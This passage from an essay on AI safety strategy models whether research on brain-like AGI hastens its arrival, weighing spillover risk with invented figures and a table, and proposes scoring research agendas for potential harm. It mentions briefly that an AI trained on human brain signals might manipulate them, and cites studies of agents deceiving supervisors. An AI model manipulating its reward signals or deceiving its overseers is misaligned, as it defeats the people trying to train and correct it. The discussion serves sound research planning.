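Suppose, using invented numbers, that brain-like AGI has a 5% chance of coming first, and that one researcher's work would lower the risk of catastrophe in that case by 0.1 percentage points. This lowers the total risk by 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005 points. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 90% with brain-like AGI that no one has prepared for and 20% with the alternative, so *d* is 70 points. The gain disappears if the same work raises the chance of brain-like AGI coming first by 0.005/0.7, or about 0.007 points, from 5% to 5.007%.

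That is an increase of one part in 700, whatever *p* is. At a 20% chance, the gain would be four times as large, but so would the increase needed to cancel it. Someone more confident that brain-like AGI is coming therefore has no more reason to accept a given proportional risk of hastening it.

The proportion depends on the other two numbers. In 2023, Byrnes wrote that he would be only "slightly less concerned" about AI catastrophe if he believed systems like existing LLMs were enough for transformative AI. A gap of 20 points may fit that remark better than 70, and it raises the tolerable increase to 0.025 points. The example may also assume too small a benefit. In the model from the previous section, with 20 person-years already spent, the next person-year has about a 0.6% chance of finding a solution if one exists. If there is an even chance that one exists, and it would remove 70 points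 of risk, that year's work reduces expected risk by about 0.2 points, twice the figure in the example.

Research that makes brain-like AGI arrive sooner also leaves the field less time to prepare. A researcher who works on the problem for ten years adds ten person-years of preparation. With 5% spillover, the rest of the field already contributes as much preparation for brain-like AGI as 55 people working on it directly. If the researcher's results bring the arrival forward by two months, the field loses about nine person-years of preparation, nearly as much as the researcher added.

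### What builders would find anyway

These tight limits would rule out almost any research if one person could easily shift the odds. Usually one person can't, because other people are already trying to build the same thing. Suppose that doubling the number of builders would raise the chance of brain-like AGI coming first from 5% to 8%, and that each further doubling would raise it by the same amount. Suppose also that a safety researcher helps the builders a tenth as much as one more builder would. In the table, the benefit stays at 0.005 points and *d* at 70.

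| People building brain-like AGI | Rise in its chance of coming first | Risk added | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0009 points | 0.0006 points | −0.0044 points |
| 100 | 0.0043 points | 0.003 points | −0.002 points |
| 50 | 0.0086 points | 0.006 points | +0.001 points |

The roughly $3 billion now committed to designs that don't mainly imitate text would fund 300 people for ten years at $1 million per person per year, including computers. On these assumptions, the work is clearly worth doing. Larger forces than this work could also hasten brain-like AGI. Byrnes suspected in 2023 that a pause on giant training runs would do so, because researchers who couldn't scale up their models would look for better algorithms.

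This reassurance is weakest for the research that Byrnes recommends. Builders would probably find a new fact about the cortex soon anyway because so many study it, but hardly any study social drives. If Marblestone is right that such signals are a missing ingredient, the relevant number of people is nearer 5 than 500, and the same calculation gives an added risk of 0.06 points, twelve times the benefit. Even a 10% chance that he is right would cancel the gain.

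I doubt the number would stay at 5 for long in that case, since Marblestone has already explained the idea to a large podcast audience and well-funded groups could act on it. Researchers could check the claim on a small scale by training simulated agents with and without a social reward and comparing how fast they learn other tasks. If the social reward made a large difference, they would have a good reason not to publish the result.

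A fair comparison subtracts *h* · *d* for work on LLMs as well as for work on brain-like AGI. Training on human preferences began as alignment research and helped turn language models into products. One forum user has argued that learning a reward from people's judgements is mainly a capability technology, because without it developers often couldn't get a system to do the task. So many people build LLMs that one more alignment researcher speeds up their development very little, but companies can use a helpful result the same week.

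### Scoring agendas for downside risk

A reader of AE Studio's research agenda proposed adding a fourth factor to scale, solvability and neglectedness: the chance that the research does harm. The reader borrowed the writer Nassim Taleb's rule of making many bets but limiting how much each one can lose. Of the company's ideas, the reader worried most about training AI on signals from human brains, which seemed to encourage the AI to manipulate those signals, and about combining neuroscience with interpretability.

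The rule is useful because having many research agendas protects against failure better than it protects against harm. The failure of nine agendas matters little if a tenth solves the problem, but if researchers on any one of them publish the missing piece of a dangerous design, work on the others can't undo the publication.

A funder should estimate a project's potential harm separately and subtract it, as the formula does, rather than multiply the other three numbers by a safety score. Multiplying by a small score makes a harmful project look like a weak one, when its value may be below zero. The funder should make this estimate for each project, since the same small field could produce both a study of how agents deceive their supervisors and a study of how curiosity speeds up learning. Applicants could say what a company trying to build brain-like AGI would do with their results, and agree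 before they start on who will decide whether to publish.
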